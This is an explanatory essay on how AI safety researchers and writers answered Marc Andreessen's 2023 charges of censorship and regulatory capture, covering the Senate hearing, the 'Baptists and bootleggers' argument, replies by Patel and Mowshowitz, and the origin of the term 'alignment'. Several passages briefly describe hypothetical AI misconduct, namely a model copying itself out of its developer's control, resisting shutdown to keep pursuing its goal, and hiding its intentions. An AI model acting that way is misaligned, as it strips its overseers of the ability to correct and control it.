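# How AI safety researchers answered the 2023 charges of censorship and regulatory capture

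## What did the investors accuse AI safety researchers of?

AI safety is research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. In the 2023 dispute, "harm" mostly meant catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Many people in the field work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. In June and October of that year, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published two essays that treated this work as a threat. He argued that some people in the field were paid to spread panic, that their campaign would help large AI companies shut out competitors, and that it was extending social media's speech rules to AI.

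### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March, according to its chief executive's testimony to Congress (Sam Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). In late March an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. NBC News' *OpenAI CEO embraces government regulation in Senate hearing* reported that those calling for a pause also wanted governments to step in if the industry refused. On 1 May news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, had left Google and was speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind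 and Anthropic signed it. The later accusation was easier to believe because worried scientists had signed together with executives who had products to sell.

Altman had testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May, two weeks before that statement. He suggested that the US government combine licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023) in *Transcript*. Under such licensing, nobody may develop or release certain models without the government's prior permission. A threshold exempts everyone below it. Altman defined his by capabilities, but legislators can also use training compute, cost or revenue. An American or global agency would issue the licences, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023),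 and Cheddar quoted him on its power to "take that license away". When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman added audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control (HygoNews).

According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, supported the idea of a federal AI agency. The industry was divided. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, asked for rules on particular uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself.

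Altman's request could be read as accepting a burden or as seeking an advantage over competitors. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train large language models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. But a start-up that hoped to build a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached at its time, would have needed the same licence, and OpenAI was better placed to get one. Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator serves the firms it should restrain. A licence that only incumbents can afford would be a plain case of it, the incumbents here being the firms already established in the market, mainly OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Altman did not keep to the proposal, and by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with a long-term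 plan to keep competitors out, though it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2023.

The hearing also mixed dangers that safety researchers would later insist on separating. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who opened it with a cloned recording of his own voice, listed harms including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud, and said his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. He said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now owed the public better on AI. Altman used the word "safety" just as loosely in his written testimony. He described how OpenAI had cut erotic text from GPT-4's training data and taught the model to refuse more than 99 per cent of requests for disallowed content. He also described a preliminary test, by the Alignment Research Center, of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously. Cutting erotica and refusing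 requests are content moderation, which means deciding which speech a platform or model may carry or produce. Companies often call the teams that do it "trust and safety". The Alignment Research Center, by contrast, was looking for an early sign that a model could act beyond human control. An outsider who had read only Altman's testimony could understandably have taken all of this as one project.

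### Baptists and bootleggers

On 6 June 2023, three weeks after the hearing, Andreessen's firm, a16z, published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on its website. The essay is nearly 7,000 words long (Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*), and most of it is a case for building AI fast. Andreessen discusses the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, destroy jobs, deepen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. He told the podcaster Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Before he discusses any of the fears, he asks who gains from them.

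His answer rests on the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory, which the economist Bruce Yandle named in 1983. Under this theory, sincere reformers and self-interested firms support the same restriction, and the firms profit from it. Baptists want bars shut on moral grounds, while bootleggers want them shut because drinkers who cannot buy alcohol legally will buy it from them. The Baptists supply an argument for the restriction that politicians can repeat in public.

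*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) describes the Baptists and bootleggers of 1920s Prohibition, then applies both roles to AI. The Baptists are the people who believe that AI poses an existential risk, and Andreessen considers them sincere: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors protected from new startup and open source competition". (Open source here means software, including AI models, that anyone may download and modify.) He named no executive, but Altman had asked for licences three weeks earlier, so readers would probably have thought of him.

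"The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," Andreessen writes. The reformers get a law, the large firms turn it to their advantage, and the reformers are left wondering what went wrong. His example is American banking law after 2008. He allows that the Baptists may be sincere and even right, but they still give the Bootleggers cover. If the theory holds, a sincere researcher is more useful to a would-be monopolist than a cynical one, because the sincere researcher is more convincing.

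The theory describes a pattern, but to show that a given rule fits it, someone has to find a firm that gains from the rule and a cost that falls harder on the firm's rivals than on the firm itself. In June 2023 Andreessen had no bill to examine, only one chief executive's outline of a proposal.

### The attack on motives

After describing the Baptists as sincere, Andreessen writes in the a16z essay that a cynic would suspect some apparent Baptists of also being bootleggers, paid by universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets to attack AI. He then says in his own voice that anyone who takes a salary or grants to foster AI panic is probably a bootlegger. Later he says that people with the job of "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" or "AI risk researcher" are "paid to be doomers".

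Andreessen's evidence for this is thin. His links lead to Stanford's AI institute, the Brookings Institution, a *Washington Post* opinion column and a grant announcement from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, among others. They show that institutions pay people to study AI, which was not in dispute. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that the Stanford researchers had set out to study benefits as well as dangers, and had found many benefits. Jacobs also argued that Andreessen grows richer as AI succeeds, so by his own rule about paid opinion his statements should be discounted too. Andreessen ends the essay by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can.

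The word "bootlegger" also changes meaning when applied to AI safety researchers. Andreessen defines a bootlegger as someone who profits because a restriction keeps competitors out. An alignment researcher on a grant sells nothing that a licence would protect. The researcher may well have an interest in alarm, since alarm can attract funding, but that incentive differs from a chief executive's and takes different evidence to prove.

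Andreessen offers two more explanations for the warnings about AI. Scientists who build AI while warning of it, he says, are inflating their own importance, as John von Neumann said of Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb. He also says "AI risk" has become an apocalyptic cult funded by rich donors, who until recently included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The cult explanation conflicts with the charge that doomers are hired, because cult members believe what they preach and a hired doomer may not. As proof of extremism, Andreessen cites calls for a ban on AI development and for airstrikes on datacentres, linking to an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment and one of the most pessimistic. Jacobs, who himself saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, called Yudkowsky "scarcely a typical critic of AI".

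These accusations rest on a judgement about the risk itself. Andreessen calls the fear of extinction a "category error". He says that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He adds that the believers offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger is near. This explains why he never weighs the good a rule might do against the advantage it might give incumbents. If the risk is about zero, any such advantage is pure loss. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent could agree with his whole argument about bootleggers and still accept a fair amount of lost competition.

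### Thought police

The charge of censorship made the headlines. Gordon (2023) took the title of his report, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, from the essay's line about thought police the next morning.

Andreessen, a long-serving director of Facebook's parent company, claims in the a16z essay to have had a "front row seat" at the fights over trust and safety. He writes that governments and activists have pressed social media companies for years to suppress content, and are now transferring the same concerns about hate speech, misinformation and algorithmic bias to AI. They do this under the label "AI alignment", which he says had come to stand for worries about social harm. He describes its proponents as people who claim the wisdom to engineer speech and thought that are good for society and to ban the rest. He considers the stakes higher than they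 were on social media because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would give whoever decides what AI may say control over much else.

He concedes that any system that produces speech will have some restrictions, since every country outlaws some content and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a framework exists for restricting even the worst material, government agencies, pressure groups and other organisations demand that it cover more, and make further demands each time they succeed. He writes that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", and offers the previous decade of social media as evidence.

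Even if he is entirely right about that record, it shows only how a few rules about content became many. A test of whether a model can copy itself out of a laboratory contains no rule about content. It would lead to such rules only if someone put the testing and licensing apparatus to a new use, and the social media analogy does not show that this would happen. A licensing agency might make political neutrality a condition of the licence, or a company might use the training methods that make a model refuse bomb recipes to restrict the opinions it expresses. Neither is far-fetched, and an agency that can revoke permission to release a model would hold considerable power over the firm that made it.

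Andreessen's proposals follow from both parts of his complaint. He would let big AI companies build as fast as they can, but without government protection from competition. Governments would neither help nor hinder start-ups, and open source AI would face no regulatory barriers. He also wanted governments to work with companies to use AI defensively against criminals and other threats, and the West to race to beat China.

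### The manifesto of October

The second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, is broader and angrier. Andreessen describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades "against technology and against life" under various names. He lists "existential risk" first and "trust and safety" further down, along with sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and the Precautionary Principle. He traces many of the ideas behind them to Communism. In the same chapter, "The Enemy", he also condemns "speech control and thought control", regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels.

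Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, offers little argument for these accusations. In June he had treated the fear that AI would kill people and the fear that it would spread hate speech as separate worries held by different people. The manifesto treats them as two names for one campaign, without explaining how they merged. It is milder than his June essay about motives, saying the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", but much harsher about caution. It claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and it calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

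Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he could have made a powerful case about the risks of slowing innovation but spoiled it with an enemies list, and 404 Media accused him of fighting a strawman. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he still had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due to attend Schumer's forum on AI eight days after the manifesto appeared. His firm has not disowned the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a conversation about it between its two founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

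### Four claims

The two essays mix accusations that call for different evidence. They come apart into four claims:

1. The motives claim: safety researchers warn of catastrophe because they are paid to, or because it flatters them, or because they belong to a cult. Evidence would come from who funds them, what they said before the money arrived, and whether they take positions that hurt their funders.
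2. The capture claim: the rules they propose would help incumbents, whatever the researchers intend. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent AI scientists, pressed versions of it in October 2023. The test lies in the text of the proposals, in where the thresholds sit and who bears the cost, and in which companies lobbied for or against them.
3. The speech claim: the work of AI safety is itself speech control. This is a question about what the researchers actually do, and how much of it concerns what a model may say.
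4. The slope claim: machinery built for safety will become machinery for controlling speech, even if nobody now intends it. As a prediction it could not be settled in 2023, and it depends on what governments and companies have done with such machinery since.

The claims are more independent of one another than the two sides sometimes recognized. For example, a corrupt researcher could propose a rule that ruins OpenAI, and a researcher who has never thought about hate speech could design a licensing office that a later government uses against its critics. Defending researchers' character does not answer the capture claim, because Andreessen had already conceded that his Baptists are sincere and may be right about the danger. He argued that they lose anyway. A researcher who showed that she had never taken money from an AI company would therefore have a good reply to the motives claim but not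 to the capture claim.

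## Who replied first, and what did they say?

The first substantial replies to Andreessen came in June 2023 from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the interview podcast the *Lunar Society*, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that had followed Covid before it turned to AI. Neither was an alignment researcher, but both took the risk of extinction seriously. They also liked technology and distrusted much regulation, so they would have agreed with Andreessen on many other subjects.

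### Patel's point-by-point answer

In "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", Patel complained that Andreessen offered aphorisms instead of arguments. He also accused Andreessen of confusing misalignment with the trust-and-safety worry about offensive or false output.

Patel listed many points of agreement before he disagreed. He thought that people greatly exaggerated the harm AI would do through misinformation and inequality, and that naive regulation of AI would probably do more harm than good. He agreed that it would be very bad if China overtook America, that technology had made life much better, and that AI would bring abundance if researchers solved alignment. He disagreed about whether people could keep control of models at least as capable as themselves.

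That list fits poorly with the speech claim. If safety advocates were social media's moderators under a new name, misinformation should have been among their main worries, but Patel thought that worry was overblown. He was one writer, though, and his opinions do not show what the whole field was doing. His remark about regulation partly supports the capture claim, although a clumsy rule can do harm without enriching any incumbent.

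Patel answered Andreessen's point that people own and control AI by saying that the engineers who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. The second example is weak, since nobody has established that the pandemic began in the laboratory. Chernobyl shows that owners with good intentions can lose control of what they build, but not that a machine might work against its owners, which is the part of the alignment argument that Andreessen found absurd.

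Patel argued that much of the harm from a Chinese lead in AI would come from developers who probably gave no thought to alignment. If so, Andreessen's call to win the race against China already assumes that alignment matters. But a government that wants its AI to repeat the official line has a strong reason to learn how to control it. This objection to Patel's argument only partly succeeds, because making a chatbot repeat the official line is far easier than controlling a system more capable than its makers.

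Mowshowitz told EconTalk (2023) on 27 June that Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter almost immediately and otherwise said nothing. Mowshowitz said he learned what he needed to know from this, but the block is probably weaker evidence than he suggested. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen told the site's writer, Ben Thompson, that he blocks people over a single tweet and unblocks anyone who asks. He had once blocked Thompson, who agrees with him on most of these issues.

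### The single dial

Mowshowitz also considered writing a detailed rebuttal but decided against it. He told EconTalk that refuting individual points will not persuade someone whose case does not rest on them. In "The Dial of Progress" he asked instead why able people argued so badly about this one subject. He had in mind Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written a response to the one-sentence statement on extinction, and he was confident that both meant well.

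He theorised that they thought public debate in 2023 could not cope with nuance. On this view, a society has, in effect, a single dial, which runs from needing permission for everything at the bottom, where little gets built, to building houses, power stations and AI systems without permission at the top. Ideally, society would favour progress almost everywhere and make a careful exception for technologies that might kill everyone, but the public will take any request for an exception as opposition to progress in general. So a person who believes in the dial will say whatever turns it up, without much minding whether each argument is sound.

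The theory includes a version of the capture claim. Mowshowitz supposed that believers in the dial expect an attempt at narrow AI rules to produce rules that favour insiders and hamper everyday uses of AI without guarding against the danger. He himself called the model incomplete, though he granted that the single dial "somewhat exists". Unlike the doomers Andreessen describes, he would turn the dial up as far as it would go, AI included, if it were the only control available. He admitted that doing so might get everyone killed, but he thought a prosperous society with something to hope for would make better decisions about AI.

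Mowshowitz's main parallel was Covid. In his account, one camp always wanted more restrictions and the other wanted a return to normal, and they argued over whether to tighten or loosen the rules when they should have asked which measures worked. Policy did become somewhat more sensible about masks, surfaces, outdoor meetings and singing, and he credited the people who had kept asking what each measure did. He then imagined a variant with a 50 per cent chance of threatening extinction unless the world suppressed it. Slightly stricter rules would barely help, and general calls for more restrictions might make matters worse. He asked what someone who knew this should have done, wrote "Good question," and gave no answer.

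Cowen had told Mowshowitz that this was not what he was doing, which Mowshowitz acknowledged on EconTalk as a weakness in the theory. Andreessen had not reacted at all. One reader of the essay wondered how Andreessen's belief in building everything fitted his reputation for opposing new housing near his home. The method is also somewhat uncomfortable, because it resembles the way Andreessen had explained away the warnings by the motives of those who gave them. Mowshowitz was much more generous, but he was still explaining away Andreessen's arguments by a hidden strategy.

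In the Stratechery interview, Thompson asked Andreessen whether he simply did not believe in the risk, thought AI was inevitable, or thought that governments could never find a reasonable middle path, as Covid had shown. The last possibility happens to be close to Mowshowitz's dial theory, but Andreessen did not take it up. He replied that he was an engineer and could find neither engineering nor science in the predictions of doom. Someone following the strategy Mowshowitz described would be unlikely to admit it, but the simpler reading is that Andreessen meant what he wrote.

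In *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (Roberts, 2023), Russ Roberts, the economist who hosts EconTalk, summarised the theory as the assumption that one must be for or against technological progress. He suggested that the real division was over control, since some people are uneasy when others can act without permission. Mowshowitz replied that nobody claims to be in favour of control. People say they are for safety or responsibility. He added that one requirement for permission becomes an argument for the next. If a hairdresser needs a licence, any other job seems to need one too, and anyone who objects has to argue against an established standard. This is much the same mechanism as Andreessen's slippery slope, with licences in place of speech rules, and Mowshowitz, a safety writer, described it as a familiar fact.

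### The trades

"The Dial of Progress" ends with offers to the other side. Mowshowitz wanted an open discussion of how far the dial theory is true and which measures would actually lower the risk. He also proposed that safety advocates focus on targeted work with AI companies and key officials, outside mainstream politics, in return for private support. They might ask less for a slowdown and more for heavy investment in solutions. He adopted Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that developers spend as much on keeping AI safe as on making it more capable, a ratio that Mowshowitz said far exceeded even Anthropic's. Safety advocates would also campaign for housing, energy and immigration, and for the everyday benefits of AI. Believers in the dial would focus on those subjects too and, if they were tired of talk of extinction, decline to discuss it in public.

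The bargain would have been a large concession for the safety movement, which had just gathered hundreds of signatures for a public warning and would have had to devote less of its effort to the public. Mowshowitz spoke only for himself, so he could not have committed the movement to it. Andreessen showed no sign of wanting a bargain, as his October manifesto made clear.

### A request for answers

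A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that has funded much AI safety work, asked others for "gut checks and arguments" against Andreessen's June essay. The member wanted good answers ready because Andreessen had 1.2 million Twitter followers and the member expected to meet similar arguments again. The member objected to Andreessen's insults, his account of apocalyptic cults, and his inference that an AI without intentions cannot be dangerous.

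The answers were few and uneven. One person, who thought both the risks and the benefits of AI were overblown, responded to Andreessen's hope that AI advisers would make wars less bloody by pointing out that inflicting bloodshed on the enemy is a large part of how wars are won. Another member linked to his own essay on survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived to be counted. He accused Andreessen of implicitly grouping AI with technologies that had turned out safe, as though that proved AI safe. Survivorship bias is a problem for any argument from humanity's record with technology, because people can only look back on technologies they survived.

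Neither answer addressed regulatory capture or censorship. The thread was more a request for help than a rebuttal, which suggests that the movement had no agreed reply in June 2023.

### Andreessen answers his critics

Andreessen talked about the essay through June and July, often to people in his own industry. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), he spoke with a partner at his own firm. In *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (Moment of Zen, 2023), he talked to the founder of an AI database company and took questions from a select audience of entrepreneurs. On 28 June, he discussed the alignment problem, dangerous information and regulation with Harris in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023). In July, Roberts introduced him in *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) as believing that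 people who fear extinction were "wildly over-reacting".

Andreessen gave his fullest answers to Thompson at Stratechery, including an attack on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be extremely capable and still pursue almost any goal, however trivial. The standard illustration is an AI that turns the world into paperclips because it was told to make them. Andreessen said the story needs a machine clever enough to escape every control yet stupid enough to care only about paperclips. He added that anyone can already have a moral argument with a chatbot, so he found it implausible that an advanced system would be incapable of moral reasoning.

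Thompson asked whether Andreessen was making an orthogonal argument himself, since he expected AI to become more intelligent than people yet have no will of its own. Andreessen compared the orthogonality thesis to the Marxist idea of false consciousness and moved on. But in *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, an episode of Aarthi and Sriram's podcast in which the hosts put some of the published criticisms to him, he said that sophisticated intentions are "not the same thing as having sophisticated capabilities". This is very nearly the thesis he was attacking, because if capability does not bring sophisticated intentions with it, a brilliant machine with a foolish goal is possible. His point about chatbots fails for a similar reason, since a system that can discuss ethics well need not act on what it says.

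His second argument was that AI has not evolved. Animals and people have fought for survival for four billion years and are "wired for combat", he told Thompson, while a machine has only what its builders design into it. This would be a good answer to the fear that AI will inherit human aggression, but alignment researchers mostly worry that a machine could resist its owners without being aggressive, because whatever its goal, it will pursue that goal better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. It is also doubtful that builders design the goals of a modern AI system in the way he meant, since they design a training process and then have to test the resulting model to find out how it behaves.

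Andreessen made a stronger argument when he repeated the essay's complaint that the believers offer no testable hypothesis. He had read *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founding text of the field, and found only speculation about billions of years. Thompson asked him for a testable hypothesis of his own. Andreessen said that AI systems already existed, and asked whether they were seizing their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the earth. Later Thompson asked what would change his mind. Andreessen said he would reconsider if an AI began to do devious things on its own initiative, such as building its own chip plants. He added that people should be alarmed if he died mysteriously and a money trail led to an AI that had hired a hitman.

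He was partly joking, but such a test can only come out positive once the damage is under way. Andreessen could accept that because he expected engineers to find and contain problems as they arose, as they had with earlier technologies. Someone who thinks a capable system might hide its intentions, or act too fast for anyone to stop it, will want a test that gives an earlier warning. Both sides agreed that evidence should decide the matter, but not on whether there would be time to use it.

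Some of the people raising the alarm had invented the technology. Andreessen said that brilliant specialists have terrible judgement outside their field, and gave the example of nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear power. Thompson asked whether the same applied to Andreessen, who had invented a web browser. Andreessen replied that he was not the one making sweeping forecasts. He said he believed in small steps and humility, and he compared the doomers to communists and others who believed in a total transformation of society. Earlier in the same interview, however, he had said that AI might be the most important advance since fire. Thompson noticed the tension and suggested that Andreessen was cautious only about the downside.

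Andreessen drew the opposite lesson from Covid. He thought the pandemic showed how hysteria destroys reason, and the campaign against AI reminded him of it. But he also recalled that his firm had been among the first in America to take the virus seriously, and that journalists had called its signs against handshakes xenophobic. So in early 2020 he was acting on incomplete evidence of a disaster while respectable people mocked him. The episode supports his distrust of public panic, but it gives no reason to wait for proof of a danger before acting.

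All these answers concern whether AI is dangerous. Marc Andreessen repeated the regulatory capture claim in the Aarthi and Sriram episode, which opens with the Baptists and bootleggers of Washington and the parallel with Prohibition. But none of the episode's chapter headings mentions trust and safety, the subject Patel had accused him of being confused about.

### The argument in the autumn

By the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November, the dispute had moved to open source. *Snapshot of narratives and frames against regulating AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on alignment appeared, aimed to map the arguments against regulation. It does not name Andreessen. Its main targets are Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Meta itself. It says Meta had found a favourable way to present the conflict, as open source against big technology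 companies that want to capture the regulator. That description could unite believers in open source, academics who wanted access to large models, and small firms that hoped to adapt them.

The post replies that wanting to avoid a catastrophe is compatible with self-interest, because the head of an AI company would die in it along with everyone else. It adds that anyone who asks who profits from regulation should ask the same about Meta. *Snapshot* suggests that Meta was following a known business strategy, in which a firm makes its product more valuable by making the things people use with it cheap or plentiful. Microsoft profited from cheap personal computers, and Apple from cheap apps. Meta would profit if many competing producers used free AI models to make content for its platforms.

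It was fair to ask about Meta's interests, but the answer does not justify anyone else's proposal. Even if Meta gained from free models and OpenAI from licences, the public would still need to know whom a given rule favoured. The post addresses the capture claim more directly when it says that critics simply assume regulation would help the leading companies, but it does not try to show that they are wrong. One reader replied that the companies were asking for rules whose fixed costs only large firms could easily bear, and that spending enormous sums to win the market was odd behaviour for anyone who feared for humanity.

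The tone had also changed since June, when Mowshowitz begged both sides to stop choosing arguments for their effect. *Snapshot* treats the public debate as a fight over which description of the problem people will accept, and asks which counter-arguments are likely to spread.

### Where were the researchers?

Few working alignment researchers answered Andreessen's essays by name. In late June Mowshowitz, who wrote a long weekly survey of AI news, told EconTalk that Patel's was the only other serious response he had seen. Researchers may have thought, as he did, that a detailed rebuttal would change nobody's mind, or they may have seen nothing in the essay that concerned their work. At first, the people who defended the field in public were those who wrote about it. They could explain their own beliefs and fears but could not speak from experience about how a safety team spends its day or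 what an AI company wanted from its researchers. Prominent scientists joined in that autumn, when Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind rejected the charge of capture in the form that LeCun and Andrew Ng had by then given it.

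## Is work on catastrophic risk a form of content moderation?

Patel complained in June 2023 that Andreessen had confused misalignment with trust and safety. The fuller argument is that the two kinds of work address different problems, attract different people and have different tests of success.

A content moderator checks whether statements break a rule, while a researcher who worries about loss of control checks how a system behaves. The researcher wants to know whether it stops when its operator tells it to, stays within the access it has, and behaves the same way when it has no sign that anyone is watching. A system can pass one kind of check and fail the other. A chatbot that constantly tells racist jokes but always shuts down on command embarrasses its maker but doesn't threaten human control. A polite chatbot that copies itself to an outside server might never break a speech rule.

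Altman measured success as a content moderator would when he told the Senate that GPT-4 refused more than 99 per cent of requests for disallowed content. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, used a very different measure in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* in October 2022. He counted an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Rules about hate speech do nothing to reduce that risk. Soares took the standard, which sounds very lax, from Yudkowsky. He reasoned that anyone who could get a very powerful system below 50 per cent would have solved most of the problem and could then push the figure much lower.

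The two kinds of work are also mostly done by different people, who have often been on bad terms. Researchers who study algorithmic bias and other present harms have long complained that worry about extinction draws money and attention away from their work, and they complained more after the open letters of spring 2023. Some of them had lost jobs at technology companies for raising such harms, and then watched similar companies invest heavily in alignment. Andreessen left out this quarrel when he wrote of a "small and isolated coterie". Inside an AI company, though, the two groups may be less separate, because one "safety" department may handle both kinds of work, as Altman's testimony suggested.

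### Where the word "alignment" came from

Andreessen supported the speech claim with a short history of the vocabulary. In his telling, "AI safety" was the term of people who feared that AI would literally kill everyone. "AI alignment" had recently replaced it, and belonged to people worried about social harms such as hate speech and misinformation. The original safety people disliked the change, Andreessen wrote, and now wanted to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". He thought the word "alignment" gave the game away, because it invites the question of whose values the AI should be aligned with. (Days after ChatGPT came out, he had drawn no such distinctions. He wrote on Twitter then that AI regulation, AI ethics, AI safety and AI censorship were all "the same thing".)

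Work on catastrophic risk appears largely separate from content moderation. In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote about a "value alignment problem" in a comment for the website Edge. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) republished much of it. Russell worried about a very capable decision-maker with a slightly wrong objective. If a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and one of those may be something that people care about. He compared the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system would prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, and that such a system could have "an irreversible impact on humanity". The passage does not mention offensive speech.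 Russell also wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and he considered such regulation infeasible and misdirected.

MIRI adopted the word "aligned" in the same weeks. Its research drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined*, an online discussion among people close to the field. That December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced a paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". One of their questions was how to ensure that such a system would cooperate with its programmers as they corrected its design. The following spring, Russell discussed his hope for AI "provably aligned" with human values in an interview in Quanta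 Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

Nobody is certain who coined the term. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry on an online reference site for alignment theory, credits Russell with "value alignment problem". One contributor to *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI, but another asked Russell in person and reports that he denied having named the problem. Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but their usage never caught on. Andreessen's claim doesn't depend on who coined the term, since Russell and MIRI were both writing about machines that might escape human control.

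The term "alignment" spread over the next few years. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it from Yudkowsky in 2015 to the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016, then to a newsletter and a dedicated forum in 2018 and to Wikipedia in 2020. Andreessen had the meanings of "alignment" and "AI safety" reversed. Another participant in the discussion had seen Yudkowsky and others recommend "alignment" because "AI safety" had come to cover all sorts of ethical and security concerns, and they wanted a word for extinction risk alone.

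Soares preferred "alignment" to "safety", but the meaning of "alignment" soon broadened too. By October 2022 he thought the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might need another. He disliked "safety" partly because people who used it often endorsed the precautionary principle, which he called "nonsense" because it forbids risks even when the benefits are plainly larger. Andreessen's manifesto condemned the same principle a year later.

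"Notkilleveryoneism" was an attempt to find a word that nobody could broaden. It is deliberately ugly, because a company can call a polite chatbot "safe" or "aligned" but would look foolish citing its politeness as progress in not killing everyone. Yudkowsky promoted the term. In March 2023, MIRI (2023) published a post about a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", treating the two words as synonyms, so at least some of the people Andreessen had in mind still used "alignment" three months before he wrote. Others wanted a more presentable term. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, was content with "AGI existential safety" for the whole effort and kept "AI alignment" for its technical side, according to *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

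So Andreessen was right that the words had changed meaning and that the people who feared extinction resented it. Some of them had complained in much the same way about the public's impression of their field. A commenter on *Public-facing censorship is safety theater*, another post on that forum, described a "potentially dangerous mismatch" between serious researchers, who thought they were reducing the risk of extinction, and the public, who thought AI safety meant automating partisan censorship and embedding "woke values" in machines. The commenter thought companies had encouraged this misunderstanding by censoring offensive images and ideas.

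Andreessen's question about whose values an AI should have is stronger than his account of the history. Russell had raised it in 2014, when he wrote that the values of the human race are "very difficult to pin down". Researchers have answered it in two ways. MIRI's definition of alignment requires beneficial goals, so someone has to decide what is beneficial. Others, including Christiano, use a narrower definition, under which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designer wants. Arbital compares this to aiming a rocket, which is necessary whatever the destination. The narrower definition avoids making researchers the judges of human values, but an AI that faithfully suppresses whatever its owner dislikes also counts as fully aligned. Progress on this kind of alignment would make AI tools more reliable for everyone, including censors.

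### Jacobs in the margin

Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, which makes him a useful source on the speech claim. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, he still calls the comparison with social media a bad analogy and gives three reasons.

Jacobs first questions whether the people who worry about AI are the same people who want speech codes on social media. He thinks they clearly are not, and gives the example of Yudkowsky, who "ain't exactly woke". One man is weak evidence about a movement, especially one whom Jacobs himself considered untypical. But Andreessen had chosen Yudkowsky to represent the doomers, so it was fair for Jacobs to point out that the charge did not fit him.

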